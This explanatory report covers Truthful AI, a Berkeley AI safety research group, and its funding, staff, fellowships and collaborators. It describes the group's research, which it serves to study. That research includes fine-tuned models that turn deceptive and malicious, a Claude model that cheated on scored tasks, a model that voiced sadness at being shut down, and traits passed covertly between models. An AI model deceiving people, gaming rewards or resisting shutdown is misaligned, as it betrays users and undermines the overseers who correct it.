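# Truthful AI: its funding, staff, structure and research collaborators

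## What is Truthful AI, and how is it set up?

Truthful AI (also written TruthfulAI) is a small non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. Its staff run experiments on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to learn what these models are unintentionally taught in training, when they deceive people, and how accurately they can describe themselves. Owain Evans, who has published on AI safety since about 2016, directs the group.

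One example of the work is an experiment that Evans described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further on a small dataset of their own. In every example in the dataset, a user who seems not to be an expert asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It deceived people and gave malicious advice, and when the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named several leading Nazis.

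The group calls this emergent misalignment. The bad behaviour went away when the researchers took the security holes out of the dataset, and mostly went away when they kept the holes but had the user ask for them for a computer security class. So faulty code alone is not enough, and the trigger seems to be giving it to someone who has not asked for it. The same model can also give a normal answer to a question one time and a malicious one the next.

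### From Oxford to Berkeley

Evans earned his doctorate at MIT with a 2015 dissertation on computer models that infer people's preferences. He then worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Evans's homepage lists FHI technical reports from 2018 and 2019, and a 2020 report for Ought, a non-profit laboratory that created the AI research assistant Elicit. He later left Ought's staff but remained on its board as of September 2025. FHI has ceased operations, according to the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) of Effective Ventures, a British charity that shared its Oxford building.

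The name "Truthful AI" is older than the group. In October 2021 Evans and seven co-authors published a long paper, *Truthful AI: Developing and governing AI that does not lie*, and Cotton-Barratt and Evans invited questions about it online in *AMA on Truthful AI*. In a call for research from his Oxford period, Evans defined a truthful system as one that avoids saying falsehoods and an honest system as one that accurately reports what it believes. A model that has absorbed a popular myth and repeats it is therefore honest but not truthful. The group evidently adopted the phrase, though its research has moved some way from the paper's subject. In a text from 2021 or 2022, "Truthful AI" almost certainly refers to the paper.

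No founding date is on record, but several documents narrow it down. When Evans gave a talk in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2023) on 15 February 2023, the university introduced him as a research associate at FHI and did not mention a group in Berkeley. By December he had a team. After Zach Robinson, then interim chief executive of the American charity Effective Ventures Foundation USA, announced that the charity would part with all the projects it housed (Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*), a commenter asked what this meant for organisations not shown on the charity's website, "like GovAI and Owain's team".

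The charity's tax returns point to a start early in 2023. Its return for the year to June 2024, listed in ProPublica's database as *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*, names Evans as "Researcher, Truthful Ai", with pay of $172,222. American charities report individual pay by calendar year, so that figure should cover 2023. It is close to the pay of senior full-time staff in the same return, so Evans was probably on the American charity's payroll for most of that year, which would mean that his Oxford title and his new job overlapped. The previous year's return does not list him among the highest-paid people.

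The team existed before it had a public name. For a time, Evans's homepage described him as "Research Lead (new AI Safety group in Berkeley)" without naming the group. That version of the page has the date July 2023 above its list of recent papers, but it includes work from 2024 and links to an interview from August 2024, so he was still using the description then. The tax return has the name Truthful AI, but an accountant would have prepared it some time after June 2024. By September 2025 the homepage read "Director at Truthful AI".

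### A project inside another charity

Truthful AI began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, without a legal entity of its own. The foundation Good Ventures records an early grant to the sponsor for "a new AI safety research group, TruthfulAI, led by Owain Evans". The funder Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since late 2025) had recommended the grant.

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. The donor makes the grant to the sponsor and earmarks it for the project. The sponsor employs the project's staff, signs the contracts and reports the finances in its own tax return. The project's leader decides what work to do, while the sponsor's board is legally responsible. In early 2023, Effective Ventures formalised this division at the sister charity in Britain with a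 scheme of delegation, which set out the powers the board gave each project's lead.

Sponsorship lets a researcher with a grant but no organisation quickly hire people and accept tax-deductible gifts, without first founding a charity, recruiting a board and setting up a payroll. The drawbacks appear later. Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, wrote that the two charities' oversight had not kept pace as they grew to house around a dozen projects. In mid-2022 they shared one in-house lawyer and had no policy for what would happen if one project's risks endangered the rest. His list of the projects they housed in November 2022 does not include Truthful AI, though it ends with three unnamed individuals doing independent research, who may or may not have included Evans. Sponsorship can also burden the sponsor. According to *What we learned spinning out a project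 from Hive to Sentient*, the charity Hive at first leaned towards sponsoring a project called Sentient Futures for the long term, but experienced operations professionals warned that long sponsorship is heavy work for a small charity and can make it unclear who owns a project and who is accountable for it.

The situation became urgent when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because both Effective Ventures charities had taken FTX money. In December 2023 they announced a settlement with the bankruptcy estate and a plan to turn every sponsored project into an independent legal entity, which Robinson expected to take one to two years. The two charities would then close or shrink to almost nothing.

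### Has Truthful AI become a charity of its own?

Other projects' departures are clearly documented. The British accounts give completion dates for the departures of the Centre for the Governance of AI (November 2024), the research group Forethought (February 2025), 80,000 Hours (March 2025) and the teenagers' fellowship Non-Trivial (April 2025). 80,000 Hours (2025) also announced its new structure, in which a non-profit company runs its services and a registered charity handles donations, each under its own board.

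Nothing comparable has turned up for Truthful AI. The British accounts do not list it among the major projects, but that means little because its grant went to the American charity. An ordinary web search found no separate charity under the group's name, no tax return and no list of board members. This is weak evidence that no separate charity exists, since only a check of the federal and Californian registers could rule one out. The group might have registered under a different legal name, and a charity that began work in 2025 could have waited until November 2026 to file its first return without being late.

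People who deal with the group describe it as independent. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, describes Evans in its profile *Owain Evans* as running "an independent AI Safety non-profit", and Evans writes of "a research non-profit in Berkeley". Neither phrase establishes that Truthful AI is a separate legal entity, because a sponsored project can call itself a non-profit in good faith. Effective Ventures' plan to release all its projects is better evidence. If it kept even roughly to its timetable, Truthful AI has by now either incorporated or moved to another sponsor, and incorporation seems likelier for a group with permanent staff and its own funding. The last firm date for its sponsorship by Effective Ventures is June 2024, the end of the period covered by the latest return in ProPublica's database.

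The gap matters mostly for governance. While Effective Ventures sponsored the project, its trustees could in principle overrule Evans or end the project, and its tax return disclosed his pay. There is no public information on who holds that power now, what the group's total budget is, or which organization employs its researchers.

### Offices, and the tie to the university

The group works from Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Constellation is a separate charity. According to its donation page, *Constellation Institute, Inc*, its purpose is to bring together people who work on the safety of powerful AI systems so that they can learn from one another and collaborate. It also runs fellowships. Its role as the group's host is different from the one Effective Ventures had, since a charity can provide desks to a research group without holding its grants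 or employing its staff.

Evans wants people, at least new ones, to work in person. In September 2025, his homepage recommended the Astra Fellowship as a way to join the team, and said that it took place "in our offices in Berkeley" and included visas for people from outside the United States. Evans and his colleague Jan Betley also supervise researchers through the mentoring programme MATS, whose notice, *Truthful AI*, gives the location as the San Francisco Bay Area, with a strong preference for Berkeley. Neither notice offers remote work, but established staff and outside co-authors, whose terms are private, may still be able to work remotely.

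Evans also describes himself on his homepage as an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The connection goes back to at least 2019, when he was a visiting scholar there. It appears to be loose, since CHAI's *Our People* page does not list him among its faculty, staff, researchers or research fellows. Truthful AI is also based in Berkeley, but it is not part of CHAI or the university.

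### Who sets the agenda, and who owns the models

Evans chooses the problems Truthful AI works on, and the outside check on his choice is whether a funder will pay for the work. Truthful AI has no department and awards no degrees. In a university laboratory, the professor sets the direction within limits that come from grants, teaching and the need for students to finish their degrees. At CHAI, for instance, Russell mentors several of the postdoctoral fellows. The university is normally the employer, but Russell's own assistant works inside CHAI and is paid by a separate non-profit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

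That check seems to have been light. The early grant was for a group that would "focus on evaluating whether AI models have dangerous capabilities". By September 2025, Evans was describing his focus as emergent misalignment, deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and its current circumstances) and out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from facts scattered through its training data. Some of these topics fit the original description well enough. Emergent misalignment fits less well because it concerns a model's inclinations more than its abilities, and the change suggests that Evans was free to pursue a surprising result.

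A safety team inside an AI company answers to the company, but it can use the company's own models and training systems, which universities and non-profits cannot easily obtain. The follow-up to the insecure-code experiment shows how useful this access is. Evans conceded in the 80,000 Hours interview that his group's original set-up was somewhat artificial, because no developer would deliberately train a model on that dataset. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, then tried something closer to ordinary practice. They put a Claude model through their standard training for programming tasks, in which the model earns a score for each task it completes, and included some tasks where it could get the score by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it developed a range of bad behaviours unrelated to code. An outside group could imitate such a training process, but it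 could not have run Anthropic's.

Truthful AI has worked with models available to outsiders. It fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and repeated the experiment on weaker models, including Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download. GPT-4o is stronger, but OpenAI keeps its internal workings private and can withdraw the service. With a downloaded model, the researchers have their own copy and can inspect or alter any part of it. The insecure-code dataset produced much less misalignment in the weaker models, so the group might have seen only a faint effect if it had used downloadable models alone. Evans suggested that the weaker models may not have fully understood why the behaviour was bad.

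## Who pays for Truthful AI?

Nearly all the money on record for Truthful AI comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It investigates causes and recommends grants, many of which Good Ventures pays. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has allocated more than $4 billion to global health, biosecurity and AI safety since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

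The funder's public records have two entries for Evans's work. One covers three grants for research on situational awareness, and the other covers the grant used to found the group. Both amounts have changed over time.

| Date | Paid to | Purpose | Amount (and date of that version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI Safety Support, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Testing whether models have situational awareness | $443,716 (undated), later $408,971 (September 2025) |
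| May 2023, according to a third-party copy of the data | Effective Ventures Foundation USA | Starting a research group to test models for dangerous capabilities | $838,620 (May 2024), then $1,171,120 (February 2025), then $1,652,076 (July 2025) |

Evans seems to have had no organisation of his own in April 2023, which may be why the first award went to three recipients. Good Ventures' entry, *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, lists them as AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field; Effective Ventures Foundation USA, which became the group's fiscal sponsor; and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had already supported the 2021 paper *Truthful AI*. The money was for salaries, office space and computing, but the entry does not show how the recipients divided it. Open Philanthropy listed the higher total in an earlier version of the entry.

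Some of this money probably helped fund *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023), a well-known paper showing that a model trained on a fact in one direction often cannot use it in the other. For example, a model that learns that Olaf Scholz was the ninth chancellor of Germany may be unable to name the ninth chancellor. The idea came from the same researchers' earlier study of situational awareness, and they thank Open Philanthropy for funding part of the project.

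### One grant, three amounts

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both list the same founding grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended and Good Ventures paid. Their descriptions are almost identical, with the same recipient, leader and purpose, but the amounts differ. A copy of Open Philanthropy's page from May 2024 gives $838,620, which Open Philanthropy changed to $1,171,120 in February 2025. Good Ventures changed its own figure to $1,652,076 in July 2025. Adding the two latest figures counts the grant twice and gives $2.8 million, about 70 per cent too much.

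Neither organisation explains the changes. The increases of $332,500 and $480,956 are too large to be bookkeeping corrections, so the funder most likely added to the grant at least twice and overwrote the old figure each time. The April 2023 total fell by about $35,000, possibly because a recipient returned unspent money. The dates show when someone changed the entry, so the payments may have come earlier.

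The third-party copy still listed $1,171,120 in August 2025, a month after Good Ventures published the higher figure. The copy was probably out of date, but a search found no current Coefficient Giving page to check it against. If the highest figure is right, the two entries total about $2.06 million.

### How far the money goes

Truthful AI has advertised salaries of $150,000 to $275,000. At those rates, $1,171,120 would pay 4 to 8 researchers for a year, and $1,652,076 would pay 6 to 11. These estimates leave out payroll taxes, health insurance, rent, computing and any fee to the sponsor. The group publishes no budget, but assuming those costs add 40 per cent to the salary bill, the larger sum would cover 4 to 8 researchers for a year.

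The group has used up a good part of that. If its only employees have been Evans, since May 2023, and his colleagues James Chua and Jan Betley, since about autumn 2024, they would have worked about four researcher-years by July 2025, when Good Ventures last changed the amount, and about eight by December 2026. So the grant was enough for a very small staff until mid-2025, but by now it would be spent or nearly spent. The group was also trying to grow. In September 2025, Evans invited experienced researchers on his homepage to get in touch about jobs.

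So Truthful AI has probably received money since mid-2025 that does not appear in these records. The best direct evidence is *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua, Dumas and colleagues, December 2025), a paper on training language models to answer questions about a model's internal activity. Its acknowledgements credit "grants from Coefficient Giving" with supporting Chua and Evans. That shows the funder was still involved, though these could be old grants credited under its new name.

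Open Philanthropy used a set of principles to decide which grants to include in its database, so the lack of a newer entry is only weak evidence against a newer grant. Some grantees publish their funding themselves. For example, the research group Epoch AI has an *our funding* page that lists every donation it has received of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, nearly fourteen times Truthful AI's founding grant. A search found no similar page from Truthful AI.

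### Are there other funders?

A web search also found no grants to Truthful AI from governments, AI companies, the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes mostly small grants to people working on AI risk) or the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which supports many AI safety groups). The search did not cover every funder's full list of recipients, so it could easily have missed a small grant.

If any source is missing from this account of Truthful AI's funding, it is most likely a government grant. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a grant programme for alignment research called the Alignment Project, which has a total of £27 million and has announced its first 60 recipients. Truthful AI's research topics would fit the programme. There is no sign that it has received a grant, but its absence from the list of recipients is unconfirmed.

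The acknowledgements in the group's papers are better evidence, because researchers normally thank whoever paid them. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues, June 2024) credits Open Philanthropy grants with supporting Evans. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues, October 2024) credits an Open Philanthropy grant with supporting both Evans and Chua, and says Evans raised the money. Including the papers from 2023 and 2025, there are four such acknowledgements over more than two years, and none mentions another source of cash for Evans or his staff. They would not reveal a donor who wished to stay anonymous.

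### Help that does not arrive as cash

The grants understate what the research costs, because other organisations supply people, computing and models.

Training programmes pay some of the researchers. Felix Binder, who implemented all the major experiments in *Looking Inward*, was on an Astra Fellowship at Constellation. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and Betley were on the same fellowship when they ran the experiments for *Connecting the Dots*. Adam Karvonen led *Activation Oracles* as a MATS fellow, and Constellation hosted the work.

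MATS can cover more than living costs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), a follow-up by another team with Karvonen as a mentor, acknowledges both funding and computing from the programme. If Truthful AI had to hire everyone who works on its papers, its grant would run out much sooner.

*The Reversal Curse* used computing support from OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. OpenAI gave the researchers credits for its paid service, which they used to fine-tune four sizes of GPT-3, three times each. They also trained a version of Llama, for which researchers need suitable machines of their own. The Center for AI Safety provided hardware, presumably for that work, and helped with computing again in 2024.

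For both 2024 papers, OpenAI also gave the researchers access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, which it did not then offer to all customers, and credits to pay for it. Anthropic contributed computing credits to *Looking Inward*.

Even with this help, the researchers had to economise. *Connecting the Dots* tested out-of-context reasoning, for instance whether a model could identify an unnamed city after being trained on its distances from known ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. But to save money, the team left GPT-4 out of one of the five tasks and generally trained fewer copies of it on the others. In one task they trained twenty copies of GPT-3.5 and ten of GPT-4. They also chose their training settings using GPT-3.5 alone. The finding that GPT-4 did better therefore rests on fewer experiments than the paper's other results, partly because of the cost.

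None of the four papers gives a dollar value for the help, so it can't be added to the grants. For comparison, in July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a $600,000 grant for computing alone.

### Does it matter that one funder pays for nearly everything?

Truthful AI's funding could stop, as FTX's donations did in 2022. Coefficient Giving is a far steadier donor than FTX was, but it can still change its priorities. The founding grant is about 0.04 per cent of what Coefficient Giving had given away by the end of 2025, but it may have been almost all of Truthful AI's budget.

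Some other groups rely less on a single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the science funder Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the Berkeley non-profit's main supporters in 2025. If one of them withdrew, FAR.AI would have to shrink but would probably survive. Epoch AI's funding is more like Truthful AI's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $451,000 in October 2026, about a fiftieth of Coefficient Giving's grant that month. Heavy reliance on Coefficient Giving is therefore common in AI safety.

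A subtler worry is that a dominant funder spreads its own assumptions about which risks deserve attention. *Connecting the Dots* had seven authors, and Open Philanthropy was supporting four of them, two through research grants and two through doctoral fellowships. When the same organisation pays for a research group and for its collaborators' training, few of the people involved have a financial reason to question its view of the field. No published critic seems to have made this complaint about Truthful AI. Open Philanthropy also seems to have been relaxed about the direction of Evans's research, since the recorded amount of the founding grant went up even as his work moved beyond the grant's stated purpose.

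The argument for foundation funding is that it keeps AI companies from paying for research on their own products. The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's effects on society, refuses all corporate donations, including from "the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". If OpenAI had paid Truthful AI's salaries, the group might have hesitated to publish the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, or readers might have been less ready to believe it.

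The AI Now Institute does not assume that foundation money is harmless, though. It says that its funding is generally not tied to specific projects and that it does not let any funder, including foundations, dictate its subjects or findings. Truthful AI's founding grant did specify a subject, although nobody seems to have enforced it, and a search found no published policy of this kind from the group.

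Truthful AI is also not completely separate from the AI companies. OpenAI gave it useful credits and early access, which OpenAI could withdraw. That evidently did not stop the group from publishing the GPT-4o results, which is somewhat reassuring. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the grants come from a fortune with a stake in one of the companies whose models the group studies. Finding other funders would not necessarily solve this. Even a government grant could include some company money, since the backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

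## Who does the research, and how do they join?

Truthful AI has only a few known employees. Much of its research comes from co-authors with jobs elsewhere and from fellows, who join for some months while a training programme pays them.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which reports the insecure-code experiment, lists eight authors, of whom only Evans and his employee Jan Betley gave Truthful AI as their affiliation. Daniel Tan was a doctoral student at University College London, and MATS lists the paper as his work as a fellow in its winter 2025 programme. Anna Sztyber-Betley, an outside co-author, is a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology and Betley's wife.

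She also contributed to the discovery, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The team had asked the fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40 out of 100. When Betley told her about this, she suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. The model refused, so the researchers tried harmless questions instead, such as what to do when bored, and got the malicious answers that made the paper famous.

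Affiliations on papers don't reliably show who works for whom. Tan's doesn't mention MATS. Adam Karvonen listed both MATS and Truthful AI on *Activation Oracles*, although he did the work as a MATS fellow, so a Truthful AI affiliation doesn't prove that someone is an employee.

### The known employees

Evans, Betley and James Chua certainly belong to the permanent group. According to Quanta Magazine, Evans moved from Oxford to Berkeley in 2022, some months before the first grants and payroll records.

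Betley was a software developer for over a decade before he turned to AI safety in 2023. He took ARENA, a course that teaches the programming skills needed for AI safety research, and then won a place on the Astra Fellowship. Evans lists him as a mentee in 2024 and as a member of Truthful AI since. In machine learning the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and Betley is first author of two of the group's main papers from 2025, *Emergent Misalignment* and *Tell me about yourself*. He, Tan and Niels Warncke contributed equally to the first. In the second, a model trained to prefer gambles to safe payments described itself as "bold", though the training data never mentioned risk. Betley is also first author of the version of *Emergent Misalignment* that *Nature* published in January 2026, titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

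Chua was also a mentee in 2024, though it is less clear how he joined the group. He had also worked with other researchers. His page in the ML Anthology index, *Chua, James*, lists a paper he wrote with fifteen people, none of them Evans or Betley, on images designed to make AI models ignore their safety training. At Truthful AI, he was first author of two papers in 2025, both on models that reason in writing before they answer.

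He also led *Consciousness Cluster* (March 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claims to be. The model then sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, although the examples did not mention shutdown. Readers asked online whether this was a side effect of training the model on answers it had not written. Chua repeated the training with the model's own answers and found a stronger effect. He evidently still runs experiments himself, and Evans's homepage also names him as a contact for jobs.

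Karvonen may be a fourth employee. A copy of Evans's homepage archived in January 2026 still listed him as a MATS scholar, but he could have joined since. No other name is documented for 2026, and no source gives the size of the staff, though a job notice from that year describes the team as "small".

### Joining through MATS

The fellows whom Evans and Betley supervise at MATS each have one to two hours of individual meetings a week, which is the programme's standard arrangement. The advertised topics are:

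- defining and measuring situational awareness
- predicting when other dangerous capabilities will appear, such as deception
- out-of-context reasoning
- detecting lies by black-box methods, which use only what a model writes and ignore its internal workings
- using language models to improve human reasoning and forecasting

Fellows don't seem to be confined to this list. Karvonen's project was about reading a model's internal activity, which is the opposite of a black-box method, and emergent misalignment isn't on the list.

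### Joining through Astra

The Astra Fellowship is the clearest route to a job at Truthful AI. In September 2025, Evans wrote that he expected "to convert some fellows to full-time positions". Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists both Evans and Betley as mentors. Constellation also expects many fellows to join participating organisations.

Applicants for the round that began in September 2026 had to know Python well and have a basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. Effective Altruism's *Astra Fellowship* gives a deadline of 3 May 2026, presumably for this round. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, selection had four stages:

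1. Constellation screened the written applications, which had to include at least two references, preferably one from someone in its own network.
2. Candidates took a coding test, and Constellation checked their references.
3. They completed sample pieces of work.
4. They had an interview.

The host organisation then proposes projects, and each fellow chooses one together with a mentor. Fellows meet their mentor every week and also meet separately with a research manager, who helps keep the project on track.

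The programme's length has varied. Constellation describes the January 2026 round as five months long, but its timetable lists three months followed by a three-month extension. The September 2026 round runs until February 2027.

For six months, each fellow receives $8,400 a month in pay and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Constellation calls the programme fully funded, so Truthful AI probably pays little or none of this.

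Constellation helps only with J-1 visas, for exchange visitors, and F-1 visas, for students whose university approves the placement. Neither is an ordinary work visa, so a foreign fellow whom Truthful AI wanted to keep would probably need a new visa or have to work from abroad.

Of the four Astra fellows who worked on *Connecting the Dots* and *Looking Inward* in 2024, only Betley joined the staff. Johannes Treutlein went to Anthropic, Felix Binder to Meta and Dami Choi to Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory. Harry Mayne worked with Evans in the spring 2026 round, and there is no record of whether he stayed.

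### Is there a route through Anthropic?

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), whose first two authors are Alex Cloud and Minh Le, showed that a model can pass on a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Evans lists both as 2025 mentees who now work at Anthropic. Anthropic runs a fellowship in collaboration with Constellation, and Cloud and Le may have met Evans that way. This is a guess based on where they ended up, and it's equally possible that Anthropic hired them after they had worked with him.

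### Applying directly, and what the job pays

Experienced researchers can skip the fellowships and email Evans a CV. The two public notices for the job, both from 2026, are AI-written summaries on an effective altruism website. They agree on the main terms, but small details could be wrong.

Truthful AI offers research scientists $150,000 to $275,000, depending on experience and location, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist, Truthful AI*. Applicants need experience in software engineering and in machine learning or language models. Published safety research is helpful but not required. The new researcher would choose their own topics, with advice from senior colleagues and help forming a project team. The group prefers people to work in Berkeley but accepts remote work from the United States or abroad, so its location rules are looser for employees than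 for most fellows. Effective Altruism's *Research Scientist* also lists a part-time option and a computing budget.

Truthful AI's pay is high for a non-profit and low for the AI industry. At CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Evans is an affiliate, a research scientist post advertised in January 2026 paid $124,200 to $156,000, according to UC Berkeley's *University of California, Berkeley Jobs* (2026). The post was for one year and could be extended only if there was funding. Two months later, Anthropic's *Research Scientist / Engineer, Honesty* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 for work close to Truthful AI's original subject. The bottom of that range is $75,000 above the top of Truthful AI's. Truthful AI can outbid a university for a good researcher, but against Anthropic it has to rely on other attractions, such as the freedom to choose a topic and publish the results.

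### Where Evans's mentees have gone

Evans publishes a table of people he has mentored, with their current jobs. The version saved in January 2026 lists 39 people and goes back to 2016, long before Truthful AI existed. Only the entries for the 23 people who started in 2023 or later reveal much about the group.

| Position in Evans's table | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Cloud, Le, Tong, Treutlein |
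| Universities | 4 | Bao, Kaufmann, Pacchiardi, Tan |
| UK AISI | 3 | Korbak, Soto, Stickland |
| Still MATS scholars | 3 | Coccola, Feng, Karvonen |
| Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception | 2 | Balesni, Meinke |
| Truthful AI | 2 | Betley, Chua |
| Elsewhere | 5 | Berglund (US AI Safety Institute), Binder (Meta), Chan (Salesforce), Choi (Transluce), Pan (Redwood Research) |

Three of the 23 mentees were still MATS scholars. Of the other 20, Truthful AI had hired two, Anthropic employed four, and four worked at government institutes, including the American one. Most of the rest were still doing AI research of some kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employed two of the 16 earlier mentees.

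Some of the jobs in the table are out of date. Evans lists Tomek Korbak at UK AISI, but Constellation lists him as a mentor from OpenAI. The table also omits people who did important work with Evans, including Rudolf Laine, first author on the group's 2024 benchmark for situational awareness, and Taylor, first author on the 2025 paper *School of Reward Hacks*. Evans doesn't explain whom he counts as a mentee.

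Evans's mentoring also doesn't account for all these careers. *Emergent Misalignment* lists Tan and Xuchan Bao at the universities that the table gives as their current positions, so they may simply have continued their doctorates. MATS and Astra select people who are already capable and keen to work on AI safety, and many of them would have found jobs in the field anyway. The same problem applies to Constellation's figure that over 80 per cent of Astra's first fellows now work full-time in AI safety. Measuring the effect of the mentoring would require comparing the fellows with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place, and no such comparison seems to exist for Evans's mentees.

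### Many papers from a small payroll

The benefit to Truthful AI itself is easier to see. Evans's homepage, last updated with more than three months of 2025 left, lists nine papers from that year. Betley or Chua was first author of four. The other five had first authors from outside the known staff, including Cloud, who was a mentee at the time, and two former mentees. Evans probably played a small part in some of these five, so not all of them are fully Truthful AI projects. Even so, three employees could hardly have produced so many papers alone.

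Fellowships also reduce the risk of a bad hire. An employer can learn much more about whether someone can design a good experiment from several months of working together than from an interview. Betley was a career-changer without a long research record, and an employer relying on CVs might easily have rejected him.

However, the arrangement takes up senior researchers' time. Six mentees in Evans's table started in 2025. If all six had been there at once on MATS terms, their individual meetings would have taken 6 to 12 hours a week, not counting time spent reading drafts and checking results. Each new fellow also has to learn the group's methods, and most leave within a year or so. Unless they keep collaborating from their next job, the group then loses anything they know about their experiments that isn't in the paper or the published code.

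Truthful AI also depends on other organizations' decisions. Constellation and MATS set the stipends, dates and number of places, and Constellation screens applicants to Astra. Thirteen of Astra's mentors work for Coefficient Giving, Truthful AI's main funder, so a change of priorities there could affect both Truthful AI's grants and its supply of fellows.

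## Which outside institutions share in the research?

Anthropic is the outside institution most involved in Truthful AI's research. Its staff have co-written several of the group's papers, and for one paper they ran experiments the group could not have run itself. Most of the other ties are between individuals, such as a former mentee who keeps writing papers with Evans after taking a job elsewhere, or a university researcher who joins a project.

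Author lists are the best evidence for these ties, but they only show that people worked together, not that their employers agreed on anything. Very long lists don't show even that. *Chain of thought monitorability* (2025) has 41 authors, including Evans and senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is a joint position paper, and shared authorship does not make OpenAI a partner of Truthful AI.

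### Eight papers and their authors

The group continued to publish at a similar pace in 2026. In April, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues published *Conditional misalignment*, about models that misbehave only in certain contexts. In May, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues published *Negation Neglect*, about training models on documents marked as false. In July, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues published *Value Leakage*, about models whose preferences bias their answers.

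The table shows who wrote these papers and five earlier ones. Some affiliations come from Evans's homepage, which gives people's positions in late 2025, or from the authors' other papers, so a few authors may have been elsewhere when they did the work. "Warsaw" means the Warsaw University of Technology.

| Paper | Truthful AI | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness Dataset (July 2024) | Betley, Evans | Balesni, Hobbhahn, Meinke and Scheurer (Apollo Research); Laine, Chughtai, Hariharan |
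| Emergent Misalignment (February 2025) | Betley, Evans | Tan (University College London), Warncke (Center on Long-Term Risk), Sztyber-Betley (Warsaw), Bao (Toronto), Soto (UK AISI), Labenz (the podcast Cognitive Revolution) |
| Subliminal Learning (July 2025) | Betley, Chua, Evans | Cloud, Le and Marks (Anthropic), Sztyber-Betley (Warsaw), Hilton (Alignment Research Center) |
| Persona vectors (July 2025) | Evans | Lindsey (Anthropic); Chen, Arditi, Sleight |
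| Activation Oracles (December 2025) | Chua, Evans, Karvonen (also MATS) | Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Marks and Ong (Anthropic), Dumas (ENS Paris-Saclay), Minder (EPFL), Sen Sharma (Northeastern), Wen (MATS) |
| Conditional misalignment (April 2026) | Betley, Evans (also UC Berkeley) | Dubiński (Warsaw, the Polish institute NASK and Constellation), Sztyber-Betley (Warsaw), Tan (University College London and Center on Long-Term Risk) |
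| Negation Neglect (May 2026) | Chua, Evans, Karvonen | Mayne (Oxford), Dubiński (Warsaw), McKinney |
| Value Leakage (July 2026) | Betley, Evans, Gałązka, Treutlein; also Dubiński, Mayne and Sztyber-Betley, who have second affiliations | Warncke (Center on Long-Term Risk); second affiliations at Warsaw (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley), NASK (Dubiński) and Oxford (Mayne) |

The Situational Awareness Dataset dates from when the group concentrated on testing models for dangerous capabilities. It has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. Four of its nine authors have worked at Apollo Research. The team presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

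*Emergent Misalignment* had contributors from at least seven organisations, none of which develops leading AI models. The models they trained on insecure code praised Nazis and became less truthful, scoring 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, below the original model. Evans helped write that test in 2021 to measure whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The bibliography dblp lists the paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, some months before the *Nature* version.

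For *Subliminal Learning*, the researchers made a model favour owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that might be linked to owls, then trained a second model on the rest. According to 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the second model then preferred owls about 60 per cent of the time. The effect appeared when both models came from the same original model, but not when one was a GPT model and the other was Meta's Llama. So the numbers probably don't contain a hidden message about owls that any model could pick up. The result matters to AI companies because they often train smaller models on the output of larger ones.

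One author, Jacob Hilton, was an old collaborator from TruthfulQA, so the tie with his employer, the Alignment Research Center, seems to be personal.

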